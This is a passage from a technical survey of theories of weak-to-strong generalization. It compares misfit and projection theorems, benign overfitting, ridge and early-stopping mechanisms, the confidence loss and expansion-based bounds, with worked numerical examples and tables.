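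They tested this with k = 100 on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as supervisor and three larger GPT-2 models as students. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had higher misfit and lower loss. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas the theorem requires the gain to be at least the misfit, up to the error term. The researchers attribute much of this discrepancy to a failure of realisability, since even students trained on true labels kept a substantial test loss. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model, which the student can express by construction, gain and misfit matched much better. This agrees with the theorem, but the gain is then measured against the best strong model's predictions rather than the true answers.

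The guarantee also concerns the loss, while PGR measures accuracy. If the true answer is "yes" and the student's probability for "yes" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, its loss falls from 2.303 to 0.916, but its answer is still wrong. Mulgund and Pabbaraju say that their theory does not guarantee a link between misfit and accuracy, though they expect the two to move together in practice.

Yao and colleagues found that, without a further assumption, their proof does not carry over to the ordinary direction, which both halves of the confidence loss use. In the reversed direction, C has the same sign for a tiny step towards the truth as for the whole distance. This need not hold in the ordinary direction, where the truth is inside a logarithm.

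There is another way to reach the ordinary direction. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's general theorem also applies to logits, and the logits of a linear layer do form a convex set. With ψ(z) = ln(1 + e^z), the student's objective becomes the ordinary KL(q, s), and the theorem gives

KL(s, f) ≤ KL(q, f) − KL(q, s)

Here the training is ordinary, but the measure of error is the reversed divergence, KL(s, f). It is infinite whenever the true answer is a definite yes or no and the student gives the other answer any probability. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for benchmark questions with definite answers.

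The table sets these results beside the experiments that the theory would have to explain.

| Work | What the student minimises | What it can learn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Theorem 1 | Squared distance to the weak labels | A convex set of functions on fixed features | Bound on squared error |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju, mixture theorem | Reversed KL divergence from the weak labels | Averages of k classification layers on fixed features | Bound on cross-entropy |
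| Yao and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Reversed KL divergence from the weak labels | A convex set of functions on fixed features | Bound on KL divergence |
| Burns and colleagues, confidence-loss experiments | Cross-entropy with a mix of the weak label and the student's own hardened answer | All the model's weights | Measured accuracy |

Theorem 2 also doesn't cover the reverse cross-entropy version of the confidence loss that Yao and colleagues tested, because that objective still contains the student's own answers.

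### Does classification need a regularisation term?

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* states that its objective includes no regularisation term. An appendix on how the theory might extend to classification predicts that misfit will characterise the gain there too, at least in part, but suggests that the objective would need additional regularisation terms. As evidence, it cites Burns and colleagues' finding that auxiliary losses lower agreement with the supervisor and raise accuracy.

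This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is weak, because on yes/no questions almost any large gain in accuracy comes with lower agreement between the student and its supervisor, whatever caused the gain. The later classification theorems also don't include a confidence term. They require a reversed loss and some limit on extreme probabilities, which are different changes to the training.

A narrower version of the conjecture is more plausible. If a student is flexible enough to copy its supervisor almost perfectly, its projection is close to the weak labels, so exact imitation gives it almost no gain. Something else, such as a confidence term or early stopping, then has to keep it away from the labels, and pretraining has to supply the right direction.

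In the same appendix, the researchers note that the direction of misfit matters in classification. In the regression theorem, misfit can only help, because projecting onto a convex set that contains the truth never moves a prediction away from the truth. They contrast this with the simulated supervisors of Burns and colleagues, which were equally accurate but produced very different students depending on which items the supervisors got wrong.

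### When training changes every layer

Burns and colleagues obtained the rise to nearly 80% by fine-tuning all the weights. The functions that a large network can reach this way don't form a convex set, since the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of a third network of the same size. Without convexity, the student's closest fit to the weak labels can have a larger error than the labels themselves. In the two-input example, suppose that the student can produce only (0, 0) or (1.9, 0). The weak labels are (1, 1), so the misfit is 2 for the first option and 1.81 for the second. Minimizing misfit therefore selects (1.9, 0), which has an error of 3.61, although the supervisor's error is only 2 and the student could have produced the correct answer, (0, 0).

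Real networks may not behave this badly. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* repeats one of its simulations with a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) after the student's linear layer, which makes the set non-convex. The gain still followed the misfit closely for all three functions. This is encouraging for classifiers that train only the last layer. But the simulations kept the features fixed and still used squared loss, so they don't test full fine-tuning.

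Full fine-tuning also greatly enlarges the set of functions the student can learn. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that if the supervisor's own function is in this set, the student learns exactly that function and the misfit is zero. The inequality still holds, but it guarantees no gain. The gains that Burns and colleagues measured under plain imitation must then come from training that stops short of the minimum, whereas the theorems apply only to students at the minimum. Xu and colleagues similarly object that it is unclear why fine-tuning should lead to the projection. They prove a version without convexity or realisability, but it includes a residual term that can cancel the gain.

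Fine-tuning also changes the features that the theorems hold fixed. Burns and colleagues showed in a probing experiment that these changes can make correct answers easier to extract, even when the labels come from a weaker model. A theory that assumes fixed features cannot explain this part of the benefit under either loss.

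## Which other theories train the student on weak labels alone?

The projection theorems describe a student that has finished imitating its supervisor, but not how training produces that student. Other analyses derive the trained student from a small model, a data distribution and a training rule, which gives a clearer picture of how an imitating student can beat its teacher. None of them includes the student's own predictions in the training target, so the gain never comes from a confidence term.

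### Fitting every weak label and still generalising

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a student that fits all its weak labels exactly, mistakes included. Overfitting is called benign when such a model still predicts well on new inputs. The student is a linear classifier on frozen features, and it has far more features than training examples, so many different weight vectors fit the labels. The training rule picks the smallest one:

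minimise ‖f‖ subject to Xf = y

Each row of X holds one example's features, y holds the weak labels, and f holds the weights. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same solution. The labels are hard, but Wu and Sahai note that soft labels would change only constants in their results.

The features are Gaussian, a few of them vary much more than the rest, and the true answer is the sign of one of those few. The supervisor uses a subset of the student's features, with less emphasis on the important ones, and learns from n correctly labelled examples. The student can compute any linear function that the supervisor can, so it could copy the supervisor perfectly. Wu and Sahai choose settings in which n examples are too few for the supervisor, so its accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. The student's accuracy still approaches 100% if it trains on enough weak labels.

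The proof splits the student's output on a new example into a part proportional to the true feature, called survival, and a remainder that behaves like random noise, called contamination. If λ is the ratio of survival to contamination, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A survival-to-contamination ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The supervisor's ratio is close to zero because its weights point mostly in wrong directions. But its errors are scattered over a very large number of features, while the little it has learned about the truth is in a high-variance feature. The smallest-norm rule favours high-variance features because they can fit the labels with smaller weights. With more weak labels, the student's survival grows relative to its contamination.

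The number of weak labels needed depends on how strongly each model emphasises the right features. Suppose the student has n³ features, of which n^0.2 are high-variance and together carry a share n^−1.5 of the total variance. Suppose the supervisor has n² features, of which n^0.2 are high-variance and together carry a share n^−1.6. By the theorem, the threshold is then n^1.2 weak labels. With fewer, the student does no better than chance. Between n^1.2 and n^1.7, the upper limit of the theorem's range, its accuracy approaches 100%. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the weak labels greatly outnumber the features.

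They also remark that if the supervisor has exactly the student's features and performs at chance, a student trained on its labels will perform at chance too. In this model, the student can gain only if its features differ from the supervisor's, so a strong model that fails when trained on the n true labels cannot improve by labelling more data and training on those labels.

### A heavier penalty, a better penalty or a head start

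Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways for a student to win. The first two use linear regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The student minimises

average (student's prediction − teacher's prediction)² + λ · (sum of squared weights)

Teacher and student use the same features. The teacher learned from noisy true labels. For noise variance σ², d features and n examples, its best regularization penalty is σ²d/n. If the teacher's penalty is at least that large, no student of this kind can beat it. If the penalty is smaller, the teacher has fitted some of the noise, and the student's own penalty can reduce that noise.

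For example, with 500 features, 2,000 examples for each model and a noise variance of 1, their formulas give a best teacher penalty of 0.25, which leaves an error of 0.236 beyond the unavoidable noise. A teacher with a penalty of only 0.05 has an error of 0.287. A student trained on this second teacher's labels with a penalty of 0.15 has an error of 0.251, lower than its teacher's but higher than the well-tuned teacher's. With a penalty of 0.5, the student's error is 0.298, higher than its teacher's, and with no penalty the student copies its teacher exactly.

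In the second mechanism, the student's penalty is lighter along one direction, which represents something it learned in pretraining. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between this direction and the truth. If the correlation is high enough, the student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher. The advantage comes from how the student fits the labels and doesn't depend on its starting answers.

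In the third mechanism, a small neural network updates its hidden layer. The true answer is the sum of an easy component and a hard one. Moniri and Hassani's example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where vocabulary and grammar are easy but specific to the task, and logical reasoning is hard but useful across tasks. The teacher starts from random weights and learns only the easy direction. Pretraining has already aligned the student's weights partly with the hard direction. One gradient step on the teacher's labels adds the easy direction and leaves the hard one in place.

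The loss here is a correlation loss, the negative average of the teacher's label times the student's output. Each example's gradient is minus the label times the gradient of the student's output, so the update doesn't use the student's current prediction, even to measure its error against the label. The theorem shows that the weights align with both directions, but it does not bound the student's test error. It also covers only a single step, and Moniri and Hassani say that excessive training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard direction.

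### A hidden layer that learns from the easy cases

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, follow the training of the hidden layer for much longer. Each input consists of three patches, two that carry a signal about the yes/no label and one that is pure noise. Easy signals always look the same for a given label. Hard signals can appear with a plus or a minus sign for the same label, so a linear model that adds up the patches can't use them. The supervisor is such a linear model and guesses on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can represent a fully correct classifier. Training updates only its first layer and minimises the logistic loss (equivalent to cross-entropy) on the supervisor's hard yes/no labels.

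The student learns from inputs that contain both the easy and the hard signal. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns from those labels what the hard signal means. The student can then label the inputs on which the supervisor guessed.

When weakly labelled data are scarce, the student eventually fits every weak label by memorising the noise patches. Its test error still becomes tiny if it has enough examples relative to the noise, as in benign overfitting. If it has too few, its error stays at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs, compared with about 0.5 times that share for the supervisor.

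When data are abundant, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that there is an early stopping time at which the student gives the true answer on every training example, so it disagrees with the supervisor only where the supervisor is wrong.

They simulated this with 40% easy-only, 30% hard-only and 30% mixed inputs. The supervisor reached 85.1%, about what it would get by guessing on the hard-only inputs. With 75 weak labels the student ended close to the supervisor's accuracy, with 2,000 it ended above it, and with 20,000 it became nearly perfect early on and then lost accuracy as training continued. They offer an intuition for the late decline but don't prove it. Once the student gets the correctly labelled examples right, those examples hardly affect the gradient, while the mislabelled ones still affect it at full strength.

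A test on altered images of handwritten digits, with a different pair of small networks, shows a similar rise and fall. The student trailed its supervisor by 1.4 points with 500 weak labels, but led by 2.4 points with 1,000 and by 0.7 points with 2,500. The standard deviations over five runs are mostly between 1 and 3 points, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

### A student that supplies its own questions

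*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), the most recent of the four, is about reward models, which score replies the way a human rater would. The true reward is a sum of components, one for each of several tasks, and each component depends on one direction in the input space. The weak model is a small network that has learned one of these tasks. The strong model is a larger two-layer network whose neurons are divided into groups, one per task. In pretraining it learned a low-dimensional subspace that contains the direction for each task, but it hasn't yet learned the direction for the target task.

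Each training step works as follows.

1. The student draws an input from its own distribution, which lies almost entirely in the subspace of the target task.
2. The weak model scores the input. The algorithm clips the score to a small range and replaces it with y = r·exp(r), where r is the clipped score. This makes the hidden direction easier to detect.
3. Each first-layer weight vector moves along y times the gradient of the student's output, and the algorithm rescales it to length 1.

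This is also a correlation loss, so the label comes entirely from the weak model. The student's distribution determines which questions it trains on, but the student's answers are never part of the target.

A constant fraction of the target neurons align with the right direction in roughly s^1.5 steps, where s is the dimension of the subspace, regardless of the dimension of the full input space. Neurons for the other tasks keep their directions, provided those tasks have more neurons than the target task or carry less weight in the reward. In a simulation with two tasks, 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, the target neurons that met the theorem's conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, while the other task's neurons stayed at about 1.0.

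The student outperforms the weak model because it ends up able to do both the target task and the other tasks, which the weak model never learned. It does not become better than the weak model at the weak model's own task, since its alignment error can't fall below a floor that includes the weak model's errors. Awano and Suzuki also show that ordinary fine-tuning on true labels makes the student forget related tasks. That comparison changes the inputs as well as the labels, because ordinary fine-tuning uses inputs from the whole space, while the weakly supervised student gets inputs from the relevant subspace.

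The analysis covers only the first layer. Training the second layer on weak labels would drive the output weights for the other tasks to zero, because the weak model's scores contain no signal about those tasks. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising changes to these weights.

### Six more analyses

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares two-layer networks whose bottom layer is random and fixed. The student has many more random features than the teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies regression in which each model uses its own low-dimensional set of features. Moniri and Hassani describe two further analyses, by Ildiz and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues, as training only a linear layer on frozen features. The rows for these two analyses rely on such descriptions in later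 papers.

| Analysis | What the student minimises | Which weights it trains | What lets it beat its teacher | Own predictions in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues (random features) | Squared error against the teacher's outputs | Top layer only | Many more features, and early stopping | No |
| Dong and colleagues (intrinsic dimension) | Squared error on weak labels, with or without a ridge penalty | Linear layer on frozen features | The teacher's errors lie largely in features that the student doesn't use | No |
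| Xue and colleagues (representations) | Squared error on weak labels | Linear layer on frozen features | Pretraining gave it features that the teacher lacks | No |
| Ildiz and colleagues (high-dimensional distillation) | Squared error on another model's outputs | Linear layer on frozen features | A weaker model's labels can serve it better than a stronger model's | No |
| *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Squared error on weak labels | All weights of a one-unit nonlinear model | Pretraining starts it close to the truth | No |
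| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Squared error on weak labels, with the smallest-norm solution | All weights of a linear model, or the top layer on random features | Too few weak labels, or too few features, to copy the teacher | No |

Dong and colleagues give the most explicit formula. The teacher uses d_w features and learns from n noisy labels, and the student uses d_s features and learns from N weak labels. Write o for the overlap between the two sets of features. If both sets are good enough for the task, almost all the error comes from noise, and

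teacher's error ∝ d_w/n

student's error ∝ o/n + (d_s/N) · (d_w − o)/n

With d_w = 100, d_s = 20, n = 1,000, N = 2,000 and an overlap of 10, the teacher's error is 0.1 and the student's is 0.0109. Doubling the overlap to 20 nearly doubles the student's error, to 0.0208. The student inherits the teacher's errors in full where their features overlap and averages most of them out elsewhere. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make. If the teacher relies on the body design and the student on the logo, the teacher's mistakes act like random noise in the student's training.

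In the linear model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the teacher and student have the same features and training rule, and differ only in their data. With m weak labels and p features, the student keeps the part of the teacher's solution that lies in an m-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. If m is at least p, the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, the student tends to keep the high-variance directions, and it outperforms the teacher if those directions contain more true signal than teacher error.

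In the pretraining paper, the bound on the student's error falls towards a floor like the one in Awano and Suzuki's theorem. The floor has two parts, one set by the learning rate and one proportional to the square of the weak labels' bias. Further training can't remove the second part.

### Students that cannot copy, or haven't yet

In nearly all of these models, the student beats its teacher because it can't fit the teacher's errors or hasn't yet had time to. The students that can't fit the errors have too few weak labels, lack the features behind the errors, or are penalized for the large weights needed to copy them. Wu and Sahai's student belongs in this group because, although it copies the labels on its training examples, it has too few of them to recover the teacher's whole rule.

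In the second group, the student would eventually copy the teacher, but training stops first. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a random-feature student learns the components of the true function at different speeds and picks up the teacher's errors only later, so there is a period when it has learned most of the function and few of the errors. Oh and colleagues' student with abundant data has such a period, as does Moniri and Hassani's network after its single step. This matches the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw in real models, where accuracy peaked early and then fell.

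Regularization penalties and early stopping can have the same effect. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), the student trains only on the teacher's labels. With a suitable combination of ridge penalty and width, its error falls faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows.

Medvedev and colleagues prove limits on this gain for a broad class of models, including ones with pretrained features. The student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does, and a student can't turn a teacher slightly better than chance into an accurate model. This probably doesn't contradict Wu and Sahai, whose supervisor is close to chance, because the two results measure different things. Wu and Sahai count how often the student's answer has the right sign, and an output with a tiny but consistent signal usually does, even if it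 is far from the true value. The October 2026 follow-up on random features adds that if part of the true function is beyond the teacher's capacity, no stopping time can improve the student by more than a constant factor.

These results also differ in how well they match real fine-tuning. Wu and Sahai, like Dong and colleagues, defend frozen features by arguing that fine-tuning often changes the weights so little that a large network behaves like a linear model. Moniri and Hassani object that Burns and colleagues got much larger gains when they updated the features. The theories that do update features simplify in other ways, such as using one layer of trainable weights and artificial data.

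### Is the confidence loss more of the same?

The confidence loss is partly another restraint on copying, since it reduces the influence of the weak label. If that were its only effect, the student would follow the same path as under plain imitation, but more slowly. With plain gradient descent and α = 0.75, it would get only as far in a full run as plain imitation gets in a quarter of one. This would be equivalent to early stopping, and the label-only theories would apply directly.

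The other part fits best with Oh and colleagues' account of why students forget. Suppose the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on two examples, one with a correct hard label and one with a wrong one. The next calculation uses the slope from the confidence loss's formula and isn't in their paper.

| Training objective | Pull from the right label | Pull from the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
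| Plain imitation | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Under plain imitation, a wrong label produces a gradient 19 times as large as a right one does. With the confidence loss at α = 0.75, the ratio is 4. The loss therefore reduces the imbalance that Oh and colleagues say causes the late decline. If the loss were added at their early stopping time, the student's hardened predictions on the training set would all be correct.

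In other models on the list, the confidence term would do nothing. Wu and Sahai's student has so many features that its training examples are nearly orthogonal, so an update for one example hardly changes the student's answer on any other. After the first gradient step from zero, its answers on the training set match nearly all the weak labels. Where they match, the hardened predictions equal the weak labels, so the mixed target does too. The student outperforms the weak labels only on new inputs, which the loss doesn't include.

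This suggests that the number of passes through the data matters. When a student first sees an example, that example's label hasn't yet influenced its answer. Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs, so about half of their hardened predictions were made on a first pass. In many of the theories, the student instead trains to convergence on a fixed set of examples. The confidence term might have an effect in a version of Wu and Sahai's model with a single pass through the data.

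The ridge penalty is a worse analogy for the confidence term than early stopping is. A penalty on the size of the outputs pulls every prediction towards 0.5, while the confidence term pushes it away from 0.5. If the student predicts 0.70 and the weak label is 0.10, the penalty pulls in the same direction as the label, so the student is more likely to end up agreeing with the supervisor. This example leaves out how a ridge penalty filters noise across many examples, which is how it helps in Moniri and Hassani's model. Still, the example may help explain why stronger weight decay did so little in the original experiments.

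### A target that depends on the student

Two features of the confidence loss have no counterpart in the label-only models. The first is that the target moves. With fixed labels, the smallest-norm student has a formula:

f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Wu and Sahai start their analysis from this expression. With the confidence loss, y contains the student's own hardened answers, so f appears on both sides of the equation, which may then have many solutions.

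In the single-example calculation, a student could keep disagreeing with a hard label only if α was above 0.5. So when α is below 0.5, a student that fits its targets exactly on a whole training set ends up as the plain imitator. At α = 0.75, it can end up with either answer on each example, so ten training examples allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different finished students that fit their own targets perfectly. A theorem about the finished student would have to account for which one training reaches, and that depends on the path training takes.

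The second feature is the dependence on the student's existing predictions. In most of the linear models, the student starts from zero and has no predictions of its own. Pretraining affects which features it has and how easily it can use them, but two students with the same features and labels end up the same. With the confidence loss, the outcome would also depend on the students' answers when the term takes effect.

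Three of the analyses, by Moniri and Hassani, Awano and Suzuki, and the pretraining paper, start the student with useful knowledge in its weights. But in all three the objective contains only the weak labels, so short training or favourable geometry has to protect that knowledge. The penalty that Awano and Suzuki propose for the second layer comes closest to a confidence term, because it would keep the student near its earlier behaviour even when the weak labels don't reflect it. Its reference point would stay fixed at the start of training, whereas the hardened predictions change as the student learns. The penalty would therefore preserve old knowledge but couldn't reinforce what the student learns during training.

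Oh and colleagues come closest to a theorem that could cover the confidence loss, because at their early stopping time the student is right wherever it disagrees with a weak label in the training set. Their model also has the kind of supervisor error that the loss should help with, and a student whose features change during training. They don't analyze the loss, but they write in their closing section that "it would be interesting to analyze" methods such as the auxiliary confidence loss in their framework.

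## Which bounds hold however the student is trained?

Unlike the theorems about students that only imitate weak labels, a few results do not depend on the training objective. They compare the finished student with its supervisor and with the truth, so they also apply to students trained with the confidence loss.

### The exact gain on one question

If a question has one definite answer, a model's cross-entropy on it is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. Subtracting the student's cross-entropy from the supervisor's gives

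gain = ln(student's probability for the right answer / supervisor's probability for the right answer)

The gain on a dataset is the average of these logarithms. Yao and colleagues prove the general form for any number of possible answers in their Proposition 1. It is an identity, so it holds without assumptions about features, convexity or training.

The identity and the resting points of the confidence loss together give the value of each disagreement. This calculation isn't in their paper, and it assumes that the student can fit each example separately. As an example, α is 0.75 and the supervisor is 90% sure of one answer while the student keeps the other.

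- If the student is right, the weak label gives the right answer 0.10 and the student gives it 0.775. The gain is ln(0.775/0.10) = 2.05.
- If the student is wrong, the weak label gives the right answer 0.90 and the student gives it 0.225. The gain is ln(0.225/0.90) = −1.39.

Disagreeing with the supervisor therefore helps, on average, if the student is right in more than about 40% of such cases. The threshold is below one half because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the supervisor is more confident than the student.

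PGR measures accuracy, so a student breaks even with its supervisor when it is right in 50% of their disagreements. A student that is right in 45 of 100 such disagreements lowers the average cross-entropy on them by 0.16 but gets ten fewer answers right than its supervisor.

When the student wrongly keeps its own answer over the supervisor's, it assigns the right answer 1 − α times the supervisor's probability. Its log loss is therefore higher than the supervisor's by −ln(1 − α), however confident the supervisor is. That is 1.39 at α = 0.75 and 0.69 at α = 0.5. When the student is right to keep its own answer, its gain over the supervisor grows with the supervisor's confidence.

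| Weak label's probability for the student's answer | Gain if the student is right, α = 0.75 | Share of right answers needed, α = 0.75 | Share needed, α = 0.5 | Accuracy the student needs on its own, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 65% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 54% | 43% | 78% |
| 0.10 | 2.05 | 40% | 29% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 4.32 | 24% | 15% | 97% |

The last column assumes that the supervisor is well calibrated and that the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's. An answer to which the supervisor gives a probability of 0.10 is then right 10% of the time. For the student's preference for that answer to raise its probability to 40%, the student would have to get about 86% of such questions right on its own.

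Under the same assumptions, overruling the supervisor raises accuracy only if the student's accuracy exceeds the supervisor's confidence. This may partly explain why the loss failed on chat preferences, where even models trained on true labels reached only about 72%. A student with 72% accuracy should overrule its supervisor only when the supervisor is less than 72% confident, but at α = 0.75 the student can overrule any label.

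Burns and colleagues found that the loss reduced students' agreement with their supervisors mainly on the supervisors' mistakes. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often students are right when they disagree. Published accuracies put limits on that share. When Qwen-14B trained with the loss on GPT-2's labels, it reached 82.2% accuracy on SciQ, compared with GPT-2's 64.7%. The student must have been right in at least 66% of its disagreements, because it could not have corrected more mistakes than GPT-2 made. On BoolQ, where the student scored 62.2% and GPT-2 scored 64.9%, the share was at most 48%. The BoolQ student could therefore have lost accuracy while still improving its cross-entropy.

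The loss also makes the student more confident in answers it shares with the supervisor. With α = 0.75, a student that agrees with a label of 0.90 settles at 0.975. Compared with staying at 0.90, its log score rises by only 0.08 if the shared answer is right and falls by 1.39 if it is wrong, so the extra confidence improves the average score only if at least about 95% of these answers are right. Accuracy does not measure this effect, because the answers themselves stay the same.

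### How much disagreement alone can tell us

The identity requires the true answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound that uses only the size of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues extended it to both directions of KL divergence in Lemma 1 of their later paper:

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C₁ · √KL

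Error here is the average KL divergence or cross-entropy between a model's predictions and the truth, and the KL term is the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions, in either direction. The bound holds for any student. A student that nearly copies its supervisor must perform about as well as the supervisor, and a large gain requires a large disagreement. Yao and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong training may limit the student's gain, because its objective minimises the disagreement that a gain requires.

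The confidence loss relaxes that limit, but the lemma allows the student to get worse by as much as it can get better. In the example with a weak label of 0.10 and a student prediction of 0.775, the divergence is 1.04 whichever answer is correct.

The lemma is also very loose. Its constant is C₁ = (√2/γ) · ln(1/γ), where γ is the smallest probability that the models give to any answer. Yao and colleagues report γ = 0.001 in their experiments, which makes C₁ about 9,770. A model that gives every answer a probability of at least 0.001 cannot have a cross-entropy above 6.91 on a question with a definite answer, so the lemma is uninformative unless the divergence is below 0.0000005. Their Theorem 1 replaces C₁ with √2/γ, about 1,414, for the limit on how much the student can gain. That limit is informative only when the divergence is below about 0.00002, where the student is still almost an exact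 copy of its teacher.

Yao and colleagues also derive a simpler inequality, in which the gain can't exceed the divergence itself. It requires a divergence of at least 2/γ, but the divergence can never exceed ln(1/γ), which is always smaller, so no pair of models meets the condition. The inequality also fails in the example above, where a student that correctly disagrees with the weak model gains 2.05 with a divergence of only 1.04.

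The earlier paper also bounds calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For yes/no questions, the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most √(1 − e^(−KL)). At a KL divergence of 1.04, that limit is 0.80, so even if the supervisor is well calibrated, the bound guarantees almost nothing about the calibration of a student that often disagrees with it.

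The confidence loss makes overconfidence likely. At α = 0.75, every answer settles at a confidence of at least 0.75, so if only 65% of the student's answers are right, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. In Yao and colleagues' language-model experiments, larger students already tended to have larger calibration errors when they only imitated weak labels.

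### When similar questions correct the supervisor

Cross-entropy depends on confidence, but PGR doesn't. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) bound the share of wrong answers directly in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They call it pseudolabel correction when a student makes fewer mistakes than the labels it learned from. They argue that this happens because a student can't always copy a mistake without also getting similar, correctly labelled questions wrong.

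They need three definitions:

- The neighbourhood of an input is a set of similar inputs. For text, it could contain all fluent paraphrases.
- A student is robust on an input if it gives the same answer to the input and its neighbours.
- Expansion describes how well correctly labelled inputs connect to mislabelled ones. Take all inputs with the same true answer. With an expansion of c = 0.5, any large enough group of the correctly labelled inputs has neighbours among the mislabelled ones, and they make up at least half as large a share. If the group contains 80% of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours include at least 40% of the mislabelled ones.

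The theorem needs expansion only for groups that the student could get right and answer robustly. The proof then works as follows.

1. Take the correctly labelled inputs that the student answers correctly and robustly.
2. By expansion, these inputs have many neighbours that the supervisor mislabelled.
3. The student is robust, so it gives those neighbours the same answer.
4. The neighbours have the same true answer, so the student is right about them and has corrected the supervisor.

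Write e for the supervisor's error rate, d for the share of inputs on which the student contradicts the weak label, and n for the share on which it isn't robust. The sharper version of the theorem, from the paper's appendix, is

student's error ≤ [d − e(2k − 1) + 2ken] / (1 − 2ke), where k = c/(1 − e + ce)

The version in the main text is simpler and looser. For a student that is robust everywhere, it reduces to d + e(1 − 1.5c). Both versions hold however the student was trained, as long as e is below one half and the student doesn't contradict too many labels.

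This bound adds the student's disagreement with the supervisor, whereas the misfit theorems subtract it. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 40 of 100 inputs, the expansion is 0.5 and the student is robust everywhere. A student that gets all 60 correctly labelled inputs right must correct at least 20 of the mistakes. If it corrects exactly 20, it disagrees with the supervisor on 20 inputs and makes 20 errors, which is the number the bound gives.

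If the student contradicts 40 labels, the bound rises to 60 errors. It has to cover both a student that corrects all 40 mistakes and makes no errors, and one that corrects only 10 mistakes and gets 30 correctly labelled inputs wrong, which leaves it with 60 errors. The misfit theorems avoid this ambiguity only because they assume the student fits the weak labels as closely as it can.

So if the confidence loss only increases disagreement, it weakens the guarantee. It could still improve the bound by making the student more robust, which is plausible because pushing predictions away from 0.5 leaves fewer inputs close enough to the decision boundary for a paraphrase to change the answer. But the loss compares each prediction only with itself, so it could also push two paraphrases towards opposite answers. In the example, each extra point of disagreement adds two points to the bound and each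 extra point of non-robust inputs adds one. To improve the bound, the loss would therefore have to remove more than two points of non-robust inputs for each point of disagreement it adds. Lang and colleagues suggest keeping the student as robust as possible on neighbourhoods while it fits the weak labels, which would target robustness directly.

They tested the theorem on film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier on text features from a pretrained model.

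| True answer | Expansion | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Bound on the student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly distinguishes the case where the student improved on its labels from the case where it didn't. For negative reviews, it would no longer guarantee an improvement if disagreement rose from 12% to 17%.

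The test is limited. Checking expansion exactly is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues retrained the student on different samples and used the smallest expansion they found, which may be larger than the true minimum. The reported bounds also match the formula with n set to zero, as if the student were robust on every input.

Expansion helps explain why some errors are easier to correct than others. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with simulated supervisors, flipping labels at random would leave most mislabelled questions with many correctly labelled neighbours, so expansion would be high. When they wrote the supervisor's verdict into the question, paraphrases that kept the verdict would connect mislabelled questions only to other mislabelled ones. Expansion would then be zero, and the bound would reduce to d + e, which does not guarantee any improvement. This is consistent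 with the near-zero PGR in that experiment.

Expansion may also come from inputs that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), learning from these overlapping inputs leads to the expansion property and to pseudolabel correction. The mixed inputs in Oh and colleagues' model play the same role.

### Averaging over possible supervisors

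The remaining bound is the version of the misfit theorem that Xu and colleagues prove without convexity or realisability. It comes with a formula for the leftover term, the residual ε:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

All these quantities are averages over the supervisors and students that training could have produced, for example with different training samples. For squared loss, the residual is

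ε = 2 · (student's typical distance from the truth) · (student's typical distance from its posterior mean teacher)

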